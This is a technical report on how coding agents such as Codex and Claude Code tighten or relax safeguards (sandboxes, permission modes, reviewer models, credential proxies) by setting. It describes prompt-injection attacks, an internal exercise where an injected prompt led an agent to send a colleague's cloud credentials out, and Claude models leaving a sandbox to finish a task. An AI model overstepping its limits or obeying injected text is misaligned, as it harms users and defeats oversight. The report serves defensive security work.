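# Safeguards for AI Agents That Depend on Tool Permissions, Sandboxing and Deployment Setting

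## What an agent's settings control

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. The tools are ordinary software, such as a shell that runs commands, an editor that changes files or a client that fetches web pages. Two of the best documented agents, Codex from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic, write code. Both can run on a programmer's own computer, where a wrong command may delete a week's work, publish a password or take down a service that other people use. Both companies therefore build in safeguards. How strict these are depends on settings such as what the user has permitted, whether commands run inside a sandbox, and whether anybody is there to answer a question. A sandbox is a limit that the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces on what a command can read, write or contact.

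### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. A second program, which engineers call the harness, has to read that text and carry out the actions it specifies. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. Suppose a user wants to know why a test fails. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, the list of available tools and a description of the working directory. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a single request to act, such as running the test and reporting the output. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Bolin notes that one turn can contain hundreds of calls. Requiring a person to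 approve each call could therefore mean hundreds of approvals per turn.

Safeguards act at different points in the cycle. Before a proposed call runs, the harness can check it against the user's permission rules and refuse or hold it. While the command runs, the operating system can block its access to certain files. The command's output then goes back into the prompt. That output can include text a stranger wrote into a web page, so Claude Code scans it first. Harnesses also cap the cycle as a whole. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists limits on steps, recursion, cost and time among the usual controls.

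At the start of a session, Codex adds a message to the model's prompt that describes the sandbox and gives instructions on when to ask the user. The message may well influence what the model tries, but it doesn't enforce anything, and the sandbox would still restrict a model that ignored it.

### Reach and review

An agent's settings control two things that are easily confused: what an action can reach once it runs, and who has to approve it before it runs. Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026 separates them, assigning the first to sandboxes and the second to permission modes. OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same distinction for Codex.

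An agent's settings control, among other things, which files it can read or change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (18 November 2026) describes a default under which commands can write inside the project folder and read most of the disk, but can't contact anything on the network. Read access is broad because compilers need libraries from all over the machine, but this leaves a file of API keys in another folder readable. The network block therefore provides much of the protection, since a command that has read a key can't upload it directly. Anthropic argues that neither limit is enough alone, because an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys if it had no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits.

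Credentials are also part of an agent's reach. A command can do little on a server it has no login for. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments (19 November 2026) describes cloud sessions in which a proxy keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues narrower credentials inside it.

An agent's settings control whether its actions need approval from a person, from a reviewer model, or from nobody. A reviewer model is a second model that approves or blocks actions in the person's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes all three options in Codex, where approval comes from the user in the default mode, from nobody in Full Access, and from the reviewer model in Auto-review. Claude Code's Manual, bypass and auto modes are roughly equivalent to these, in the same order.

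An agent's review and sandbox settings vary independently. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* includes two configurations in which Codex never asks for approval. In one, meant for automated pipelines, Codex can only read files. In the other, which OpenAI advises against using, it has no sandbox at all. Someone who knows only that an agent "runs without approval" therefore knows very little about the danger.

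Approval and sandboxing do interact. In Codex, an approval request is typically a request to act outside the sandbox. By default, Claude Code lets a command that ran in the sandbox try again outside it, subject to the permission rules, though a strict mode prevents this. Careless review can therefore weaken the sandbox's limits. A sandbox also may not cover everything the agent does. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the file tools or external connectors, and Bolin describes a similar gap for connectors in Codex.

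### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of unwanted agent actions. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes a step towards it that the user never authorised. For example, one user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and it issued a command to delete those on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far an action's effects will spread, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output that redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

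These can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task. That sounds like overeagerness, but a record of the actions alone might not be enough to tell.

The same post also names the user as a cause, which the list of four leaves out. Some users deliberately direct an agent to do harm. Presumably many more are careless, and tell the agent to skip a check that annoys them or run a destructive command they don't understand. The user is usually the one who catches the agent's errors, so manual approval won't help much when the user is the source of the trouble. A reviewer model that compares each action with the user's request won't flag the action either, because the two match.

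In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, though this was a test of one prompt and not a general failure rate. Anthropic classes this as prompt injection, even though the instruction came from the user and so looked authorised. Anthropic believes that limiting which files the agent could read or where it could send data would have prevented this. Such a limit works whatever the cause, whereas review depends on spotting something wrong.

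### From setting to safeguard

A setting-dependent safeguard is a rule that chooses a response based on one or more trigger signals, which are facts about the configuration or the surroundings. Signals can include the permission mode, the presence of a sandbox or the absence of a user. The response is to allow the action, ask a person, send the action to a reviewer model, deny it, or isolate it. Zhou and colleagues point out that such rules come from several levels (the user, the project, the organisation), so the same agent can work under different policies in two companies without any change to the model.

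People tend to picture these rules as tightening protection when danger rises. Many do, but plenty relax it, and some do both:

- Codex, as of June 2026, recommends read-only mode for a folder without version control, presumably because nobody could restore an earlier version.
- Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules (stored instructions that let matching calls run without asking) when a session enters auto mode, so that risky commands still reach the reviewer model.
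- Claude Code on Linux or macOS refuses to start in bypass mode under the machine's all-powerful root account, but drops the refusal inside a sandbox that it recognises.
- Codex normally searches a stored index of the web. Under full access it switches to live pages.

The restriction on root accounts is relaxed because the sandbox already limits the damage, and this reason can be checked. Anthropic states the general principle that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight." Codex's search rule doesn't follow this principle. With full access, the agent has no sandbox and also reads live pages, where OpenAI itself sees more exposure to prompt injection. No new limit replaces the sandbox. Users who choose full access may want fewer restrictions overall, but defending the search rule on that basis requires evidence about what users want, which the relaxation for root accounts doesn't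 need.

### One command in four settings

The command `git push` sends saved changes from a programmer's copy of a project to a copy on a server such as GitHub. The text of the command can be the same in every case below.

The first case is a private project on a laptop, with the owner watching. The agent might push half-finished work or push to the wrong branch. A forced push, which overwrites the history on the server, could destroy a colleague's changes. The owner knows which branch is which, so manual approval is worth the few seconds it takes. In Claude Code's auto mode (November 2026), an ordinary push to the project's own repository runs without a prompt, while the reviewer model blocks a forced one by default. It also blocks pushes after the user has typed "don't push", but that instruction exists only in the conversation and can be lost when the harness condenses a long session to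 save space. A deny rule persists because it is stored in the settings.

When the same job runs overnight, nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so either the work stalls or the harness needs a fixed reply. For scripted runs that set no permission mode, Claude Code has denied any call that still needs approval since version 2.1.302. A bad push can also do more harm overnight, because a push to some branches can trigger a public release and hours may pass before anyone notices. Limiting the agent's credential to one branch is better than allowing every push, which lets the bad ones through with the good. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy, for Claude Code on the web, that holds the real GitHub token and attaches it only after verifying, for example, that the push goes to the configured branch.

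In an offline container, the agent's commands have no network access, so the push fails, though the harness must still contact the model's provider. Approval prompts would only slow the work, and a reviewer model would have nothing useful to stop. The remaining risk is in the project folder, if the container has permission to write to it. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent inside the Codex sandbox could alter code that the user's own editor later runs outside it, and that the change might not appear in the usual list of modified files. The safeguard that matters here is having someone inspect what came out of the container before running or publishing it. Anthropic's guide recommends such a check after unattended runs.

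A push to a public repository differs from the others because it can disclose information permanently. Even if the owner deletes a leaked password within a minute, strangers may already have copied it. Watching the session helps less here because the command `git push` doesn't show what the push contains. An egress control, which limits the outside destinations that commands can contact, also helps little if it works by domain, since private and public repositories often share one. The useful safeguards are a credential that doesn't cover the public repository and a check on the content. Claude Code's auto mode blocks pushes of secrets and personal data to a repository "known to be public". If the repository's visibility isn't established, the reviewer model doesn't block the push for that reason alone and applies its other rules, so this protection depends on reliable information about visibility.

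### Where a safeguard starts, and who can move it

A safeguard that works in one of these settings may still be off when it is needed. Whether it is on depends on its default state and on who can turn it on or off.

A default-on safeguard works from the first launch, usually with a way to opt out. The Codex sandbox, for example, applies automatically in the default permissions mode, but a user can turn it off by selecting full access. An opt-in safeguard stays off until someone turns it on, as with sandboxing in Claude Code for individual developers. The two products' defaults are roughly reversed for the reviewer model. According to Claude Code's November 2026 documentation, interactive sessions use the reviewer by default, and users can switch to Manual mode instead. According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, approvals go to the user unless someone selects Auto-review. Whether a default-on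 reviewer adds protection depends on what it replaces. Anthropic describes its own as a substantial improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step back for someone who reads every approval prompt carefully.

A safeguard is administrator-imposed when an organisation doesn't let its staff choose whether to use it. Companies can use managed settings to force Claude Code's built-in sandbox on and to forbid bypass mode. They can't require a container through Claude Code alone, because it also runs without one, so they need separate software that controls what employees install.

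A fixed safeguard stays in force in every ordinary permission mode. Deny rules in Claude Code are an example, though somebody has to write them, and an extension the user installed can still approve some of the calls they cover. Another example is the check on commands that would delete the home directory or the root of the disk. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code refuses such a command or prompts the user, and no allow rule can approve the command once the check has recognised it. Since version 2.1.311, a user can turn off that prompt in bypass mode by setting one variable before launch, but Anthropic advises doing so only in an isolated environment whose contents the user does not need to keep.

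## Which settings tighten or relax a safeguard

Settings can only adjust safeguards that a harness has, and some harnesses have very few. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses, including Google's Gemini CLI. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is a research tool of about 100 lines whose only safety controls are limits on cost and on the number of steps. Codex has the most elaborate set, with permission rules, a reviewer model and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. The researchers also compared releases of eight of the harnesses about three months apart, and found that developers had moved rules about the agent's behaviour out of the model's prompt and into configuration, where the harness can enforce them.

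The table gives the main rules that OpenAI and Anthropic document for their own agents. The Codex rules come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood on 26 May 2026, and the Claude Code rules from Anthropic's guide to permission modes of 24 November 2026. Either company may have changed a rule since.

| Trigger signal | Response | Effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project folder has no version control | Recommends read-only access | Tighter | Codex |
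| A cloud job moves from setup to the agent's own work | Removes secrets and, by default, internet access | Tighter | Codex cloud |
| Nobody can answer an approval prompt | Denies the call | Tighter | Claude Code |
| The user starts bypass mode as root | Refuses to start | Tighter | Claude Code |
| A recognised sandbox surrounds that root session | Drops the refusal | Looser | Claude Code |
| A connector's label marks a call as destructive | Requires approval | Tighter | Codex |
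| The organisation has the HIPAA configuration | Starts sessions in Manual mode instead of auto mode | Different reviewer | Claude Code |
| The user selects full access | Switches web search from stored to live pages | Looser | Codex |
| Bypass mode is available in a terminal session, even if unused | Stops enforcing the blocks of plan mode | Looser | Claude Code |

### The project and where it runs

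Codex checks for version control at launch. If the folder is version-controlled, it recommends a preset that lets the agent write inside the project but makes it ask before writing elsewhere or using the network. Otherwise, it recommends a preset that requires approval for every edit and command. The user can still pick the looser preset. OpenAI had this check in place by March 2026.

A version-controlled folder is a crude signal that work can be recovered, because version control restores only what has been committed. Claude Code's auto mode checks for uncommitted work more directly. Before a command that would discard such work, the harness runs `git status`, which lists changes that no saved version contains, and passes the result to the reviewer model. By default, the reviewer also blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began, but it lets the agent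 delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session.

Codex cloud runs jobs in containers on OpenAI's servers, in two phases. During setup, scripts can use the network to install the libraries the project needs, and they can use secrets, such as a password for a private package store. Codex cloud then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default. The two phases probably differ because setup follows a script somebody wrote beforehand, while the agent's behaviour depends partly on what it reads. An attacker's instructions in a project file could redirect the agent, but by then it has no configured secrets to take and no connection to send them over. By default, the agent also can't do work that needs either one, such as running a test that has to log in to a live service. A user can turn on internet access for the agent phase, but OpenAI provides no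 matching exception for secrets, so Codex cloud still removes them.

In Claude Code, a setting's effect also depends on where it is stored. A project's settings file often comes from whoever wrote the project. The harness ignores auto mode or bypass mode if that file selects it, but accepts either from the user's own settings file. Cloud sessions also ignore a bypass setting in the user's file. Anthropic wants to ensure that downloading a repository can't start a cloud session without review.

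### Whether a person can answer

A scripted Claude Code run starts in Manual mode unless someone has set another mode. In a scripted run, this mode denies calls that would otherwise prompt for approval. The script's author can approve calls in advance with allow rules, or supply a program that answers the prompts.

Before version 2.1.302, a scripted run with no permission mode set could start in auto mode if it didn't fetch feature flags, the remote switches that Anthropic uses to turn features on and off. Disabling telemetry was one way to stop a run from fetching them. Users who changed this privacy setting could therefore also change whether a risky call went to a reviewer model or was denied outright, probably without most of them expecting it.

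For unattended Codex runs, OpenAI's *Command line options* recommends the approval policy `never`. The agent then gets no approvals and does what it can inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes scripted runs as using sandbox and approval settings explicitly chosen beforehand. An October 2025 version of that guide, *Non-interactive mode* (2025), gives read-only access as the default, and the configuration OpenAI listed for automated pipelines in May 2026 was also read-only.

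With cautious settings, an unattended agent in either Claude Code or Codex can do little more than read. The products differ when the agent needs to do more, such as run a project's tests and update its changelog every night. In Claude Code, the owner can add one allow rule for the test command and another for the edit, and the harness still denies everything else that needs approval. In Codex, the owner would typically let commands write in the project folder, which also lets commands the owner didn't anticipate write there. The Claude Code setup is narrower, but it works only if the harness matches each command to the right rule, while the Codex sandbox doesn't have to interpret commands.

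A safeguard can be looser when the user is absent. In auto mode, the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the project's folders, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. In scripted and background sessions, it allows the read without asking, although it blocks some other actions when no one is there to approve them. Reading a file can't damage it, but it can put a password into the model's prompt. Anthropic offers a separate setting that makes the file tools refuse such reads in every mode, and anyone running auto mode overnight has good reason to turn it on.

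People also leave mid-session. When the agent tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, auto mode and bypass mode show a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code denies the command and gives the agent alternative instructions. After three unanswered prompts, it stops showing the prompt and immediately denies further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. This works better than a setting chosen at launch because it depends on whether someone is at the keyboard at the time.

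The reviewer model has a similar fallback, which also depends on a user being present. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A scripted run usually has nobody to ask, so the harness refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps an overnight job running, but it also removes a natural stopping point, and nobody will find out until morning why the actions were blocked. Twenty blocked actions suggest that either the reviewer lacks information about the company's systems or the agent is doing something it shouldn't.

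### Privilege and isolation

Claude Code refuses to run as root unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. If it fails to detect a real sandbox, it still refuses, and the user loses some time but no files. Anthropic also provides a container configuration that runs Claude Code under an ordinary account, so users working in a container don't have to rely on this exception.

OpenAI leaves a similar decision to the user. The Codex sandbox may not work inside Docker, a common program for running containers, because a container can block the operating-system features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises making the container itself the boundary and running Codex inside it with full access. Claude Code tests for a sandbox before relaxing one rule, whereas this arrangement relies on the user to judge that the container is secure and gives up the whole Codex sandbox. A container protects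 the rest of the machine but not its own contents, and OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything inside, including the user's Codex credentials. It recommends the arrangement only for repositories the user trusts.

A request for more access can also trigger review. In Claude Code's auto mode, a sandboxed command has no network access by default. To run a command that needs the network, the agent must list the hosts the command will contact, and the reviewer model judges the list and the command together. If the reviewer approves, the command can contact those hosts, but later commands don't inherit that access. This review happens even if the user has an allow rule for the command, because the rule doesn't cover which hosts the command contacts.

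### The kind of tool

Agents reach calendars, databases and other services through connectors, which are tools that an outside company may have written. A connector can carry labels that describe what its calls do. As of 7 June 2026, OpenAI's Codex always requires approval for a call labelled "destructive", even if the tool is also labelled read-only. This safeguard depends on the connector's developer having labelled the tool correctly.

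A call that requires approval doesn't necessarily reach a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the reviewer model is turned on, it handles connector calls that need approval because of their labels. Requests for permission to operate an application through Computer Use, in which the agent works an on-screen interface, still go to the user. In Claude Code, if a connector's developer marks a tool as requiring user interaction, auto mode prompts the user directly, whatever the allow rules permit. In Claude Code's mode for pipelines that never wait for input, the harness denies these calls.

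Most tools have both harmless and harmful uses, so the kind of tool alone is a weak signal. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of policy violations for training and testing guard models. Every violation uses a tool that the agent had permission to use, so a rule based only on the tool's name would miss all of them. Telling violations from acceptable calls requires checking the arguments, the resource involved or the circumstances. Stating the policy in the agent's prompt didn't reliably prevent violations. A trained guard model cut the attack success rate by a further 40 to 44 per cent in relative terms and rejected fewer legitimate calls.

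Claude Code's reviewer judges a push separately from ordinary pushes if the branch's name, such as `production`, indicates that software is published from it.

### The customer and the data

Claude Code's auto-mode default doesn't apply to organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, named after the American law that protects health records. Their sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in Manual mode unless a setting or launch option selects another mode. The terminal displays a notice that auto mode isn't the organisation's default, but VS Code doesn't.

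Anthropic doesn't explain the exception there. One plausible reason is that a hospital or insurer should decide deliberately whether a second model may approve actions near patient records. If so, the exception is a mild measure, because it changes only the default. Auto mode and bypass mode both stay available, and a developer can switch to auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, without a confirmation prompt. To rule out both modes, an organisation has to disable each one in its managed settings.

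Anthropic leaves most other differences between customers to whoever deploys the agent. Its *Securely deploying AI agents* contrasts running an agent on a developer's laptop with running one on a shared system where a company processes many customers' data. There, an ordinary container may not be enough, because it shares a kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host machine, and a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. The program gVisor adds a layer between the container and the kernel.

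That layer barely slows pure calculation, but it makes simple requests to the operating system about twice as slow and can slow work that opens and closes many files by a factor of 10 to 200. Anthropic considers this slowdown often worth accepting when several customers share a system or when the agent handles untrusted content. On a laptop with one owner and trusted code, the same protection might make the agent almost unusable and add very little security, since building a large program can involve opening thousands of files.

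### Fixed safeguards

Some files are dangerous to change because other programs act on them automatically. A shell's startup file runs whenever the user opens a terminal, and Git's folder can hold scripts that run at every commit. Changing the agent's settings file is even more dangerous, because it could loosen the other safeguards. Both companies treat such files as protected paths, even in a project where the agent can otherwise write freely.

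Codex keeps the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only inside a writable project. A commit writes to `.git`, which holds the project's history, so committing should need approval, a daily nuisance for users. Claude Code protects a much longer list of paths, including shell startup files, editor settings and package manager settings. Allow rules in settings files can't approve writes to these paths in advance, and auto mode sends such writes to the reviewer model.

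Both lists stay in force as a user grants permissions one by one, but neither applies under the most permissive setting. In Codex, full access removes the sandbox and, with it, the read-only protection for folders. In Claude Code's bypass mode, writes to protected paths run immediately.

The check on deleting critical directories, by contrast, normally stays on even in bypass mode. It covers the home folder, the root of the disk, the folders directly below the root, and the working directory and its parents. Hardly anyone wants to delete their home folder, so keeping the check on seldom interferes with real work, and a single correct refusal can save years of files.

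How Claude Code handles a command to delete the home folder or a system folder depends on the shell. In Bash, the usual shell on Linux, it may ask the user and proceed if they approve. In PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, it refuses to run the standard delete command on these folders without asking the user, whatever the mode.

Anthropic warns that the check can miss commands and doesn't replace a sandbox. But commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the working directory, so they can also delete it. Version control may not help, since the project's history is normally in the `.git` folder inside that directory. The dependable protection is a copy on another machine.

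### Linked relaxations

In the next group of rules, changing one setting also loosens a second safeguard that the user may not have thought about. The clearest case is Codex, which switches to live web search under full access.

Because of this link, people who follow OpenAI's advice on Docker also get live search. They choose full access because the Codex sandbox won't run in their container, but the container doesn't make live pages safer. A user can prevent this by setting the search mode explicitly, and an organisation can prevent it for everybody. OpenAI's own staff can't trigger the link because, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's managed settings rule out full access and permit only stored search results. Its network policy also requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

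In Claude Code, having bypass mode available in a terminal session relaxes a safeguard in plan mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes without making them. Normally the harness blocks edits until the user approves the plan. When bypass mode is available, the agent is still instructed not to edit, but the harness doesn't block it. If the agent tries to edit a file or run a command, the action goes ahead without a prompt. The exceptions are deletions of critical directories and anything covered by a rule the user wrote to force a prompt.

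This can happen even when bypass mode is not active, because one launch option only adds it to the list of modes the user can switch to. If a user starts a session with that option and then selects plan mode to be careful, plan mode instructs the model instead of enforcing the block the user might reasonably expect. Sessions without an interactive terminal keep the blocks.

In Claude Code's Code Mode, the agent writes a small program that makes several tool calls. The reviewer model checks the program once before it runs instead of checking each call. This may be a reasonable tradeoff, since the whole program can reveal a purpose that separate calls would hide. Still, a user who turns on Code Mode for speed also changes how the review works.

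Some links between settings and safeguards are easy to see. When the user approves a plan in a session that started with bypass mode enabled, one of the options, shown in capital letters, is to switch to bypass permissions. This relaxes the safeguards a lot, but the user reads about the change when choosing it.

Links can also tighten a safeguard. By default, a Claude Code session in bypass mode holds messages from the user's other sessions until the user approves them, unless the sending session identifies itself as also running without prompts. This makes sense because a message can contain instructions, and a session in bypass mode has almost nothing else to stop it from acting on them.

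### Attribute-based access control

Most of the product rules above depend on a single fact, such as a label on a tool or the absence of a user. The refusal to run as root depends on both the account and the sandbox. Security engineers call the general form attribute-based access control, in which a system records attributes of everything involved in an action and makes decisions by applying written policies to combinations of those attributes.

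*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for agents. About ten lines added to the agent's code send each proposed tool call to a central server. The server applies policies that can refer to the agent's identity, the tool and its arguments, the address the call would contact, and what has already happened in the session. It then allows the call, denies it or sends it for review. One server can supervise many agents, so a company could write its policies once instead of configuring every product separately. Luo and colleagues present the software without testing it or writing out a policy.

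Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, do both for a similar system called SEAgent. Before the agent starts, every tool gets five labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. During a task, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved and checks it against its policies before each new call.

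One of these three-line policies stops private data from leaving by email. The goal line sets the response, here `deny`. The path line describes a route from some tool A, through any number of steps, to the tool that sends email. The rule line limits the policy to cases where A is labeled `PERSONAL` for privacy and `HIGH` for sensitivity. If an agent looks up a medical record and then tries to send an email, SEAgent blocks the email.

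It would also block an email to the patient's own doctor, even if the user had asked to send it. A policy can use `ask` instead of `deny`, or include a condition on the recipient's address, but somebody has to anticipate the case. SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attacks succeeded in 39.14 per cent of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. On another benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent raised no false alarms in tasks with one or two tools, but it wrongly stopped 5.13 per cent of tasks with three or more.

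That percentage comes from only two tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment, which broke a policy against important changes that follow from unfiltered outside information. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would stop the false alarms. But strangers can edit Wikipedia, so it is the kind of source the policy is meant to guard against.

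The finding of zero successful attacks needs cautious reading, because Ji and colleagues wrote the policies with these kinds of attack in mind and people corrected the labels by hand. A system can also stop attacks by refusing a lot of legitimate work, and a false-alarm rate measured on API-Bank can't show how often SEAgent would do so on AgentDojo's tasks. In a second API-Bank test, which added SEAgent's memory component, the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97 to 68.29 per cent. It fell from 74.39 to 50 per cent on two-tool tasks but rose on the others. The memory component, rather than the policies, may have caused the overall drop.

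*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives revised figures for Progent, another policy system for agents, from tests on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, with OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. Progent's policies cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Task completion fell from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent when there was no attack, but rose from 54.0 to 61.3 per cent under attack, presumably because fewer attacks pulled the agent away from its work. The three-point loss on ordinary tasks is small relative to the protection gained, at least against the attacks in this benchmark.

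Progent also checks policy changes made during a task, using an automated logic checker to compare the new version with the old. If the new version only narrows what the agent may do, it takes effect without approval. If it permits anything new, somebody has to approve it first. Under a rule like that, a Codex user who selected full access would keep the stored search index until they separately agreed to live pages.

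## The case for limits enforced by the environment

An approval rule helps only if whoever answers the request decides correctly. People and models both get some decisions wrong, so some security engineers want to rely mainly on limiting what an agent can reach. Anthropic takes this view in *How we contain Claude across products*, which splits risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, access it would have refused to grant a year before the post.

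People who see many approval prompts stop reading them, and reviewer models miss some dangerous actions. Training the agent to resist attacks helps, but it also fails some of the time. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. If an operating system rule blocks access to a file, repeated attempts won't get past it unless the rule has a flaw.

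In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, compares this with how companies came to handle malware. About a decade ago, security teams stopped trying to prevent every malicious program from running. They began to assume that some would, and concentrated on limiting the spread. McKerchar wants security teams to also assume that an attacker will at some point control the model.

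The underlying ideas are much older than language models. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) treats agent isolation as a case of the confinement problem, which is how to run a program without letting it leak the data it works on. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Two of that paper's principles are least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs, and complete mediation, which means checking every access, not just the first.

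People who hold this position also think that an agent inside a tight boundary needs less supervision. OpenAI (2026) writes that, in its own use of Codex, everyday actions should run without friction inside a bounded environment and riskier ones should stop for review. But Barbaste and colleagues found that two very large harnesses, Hermes and OpenCode, had no operating-system sandbox of their own in July 2026. Hermes relies on a choice of six outside environments for containment, and OpenCode relies on permission rules.

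### How the boundary works

A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or a network connection. An operating-system sandbox attaches rules to a running program, and the kernel blocks any system call that breaks them. Any other program that the sandboxed program starts inherits the same rules.

This inheritance is a big advantage over checking commands one at a time. Suppose an agent runs `npm test`. The harness receives only that command, but the test script may start a dozen other programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that the harness can't monitor or control what those programs do. A July 2026 post by the consultancy Scott Logic adds that a coding agent has to run code it wrote itself to be of much use. A permission rule that allows this effectively allows whatever the code does.

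Operating systems provide different sandboxing mechanisms. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, which applies a policy to a program and everything it starts. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the machine, so that a protected folder can be read-only or missing. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict access to files and seccomp, which filters system calls, to block the network.

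Blocking all network access also stops ordinary work, such as downloading a library. The usual compromise is an egress allowlist, which names the destinations that commands may contact. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, as of May 2026, Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested site against the list and, by default, prompts the user about new sites. It doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends.

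Containers separate the agent from the machine more fully, with their own files, shells and language runtimes, but they still share the machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who controls that kernel still has to break the software that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a lighter version called a microVM, which has a minimal kernel and which Amazon uses to run its cloud customers' code. Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers but leaves open how they compare with Seatbelt, because that depends on the attack.

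Credentials can stay outside the boundary, as the GitHub token does in Claude Code's cloud sessions. McKerchar notes that if the agent still chooses the address for its requests, the credential could end up in the wrong place. A stricter design gives the agent a tool with a fixed address and format, such as one that only lists a firewall's rules, but somebody then has to define a tool for every service the agent uses.

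NVIDIA considers three limits mandatory: commands must not contact arbitrary sites, write outside the project folder, or change the agent's configuration files, wherever those files are. It says users shouldn't be able to approve exceptions to the limit on configuration files. NVIDIA also opposes storing approvals, because an approval given for a good reason can let a later attack through. OpenAI and Anthropic are more lenient. OpenAI's staff can approve a type of action for a whole session, and a Claude Code user can permanently allow a site.

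*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) stresses that a boundary protects only against actions that pass through it. NVIDIA warns that hooks (commands that a harness runs automatically at certain events) and connectors' startup commands often run outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. It fixed them by ignoring the project's settings until the user agrees.

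The boundary may also be missing. As of May 2026, if Claude Code's sandbox couldn't start, the harness showed a warning and ran commands without it. An administrator could make this a hard failure instead.

### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products.

| Product | Boundary | What a failure can mainly damage | What the user has to judge |
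|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The contents of that container | Nothing |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | The project folder | Shell commands |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user has shared | Which folder to share |

In claude.ai, a chat product, the agent's code never runs on the user's machine. It runs in a container that protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers apart, and the container's files last for one session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) similarly recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to the next. However, because the code runs away from the user's machine, the agent can't work on the user's files where they are.

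Claude Code has to work on the user's files. At launch, it could read freely but needed the user's approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers, who can read shell commands and already install strangers' code several times a week. Even so, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and Anthropic added a sandbox.

Cowork does general office work, and most of its users can't read shell commands. In Anthropic's example, an accountant asked to approve a `find` command that deletes every temporary file under a folder could only guess whether it was safe. Asking adds no protection if the user can't judge the request, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that is always on and has no exceptions. Cowork's virtual machine contains only the folders the user or the product connected to it, and the user's credentials stay outside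 it in the computer's own password store.

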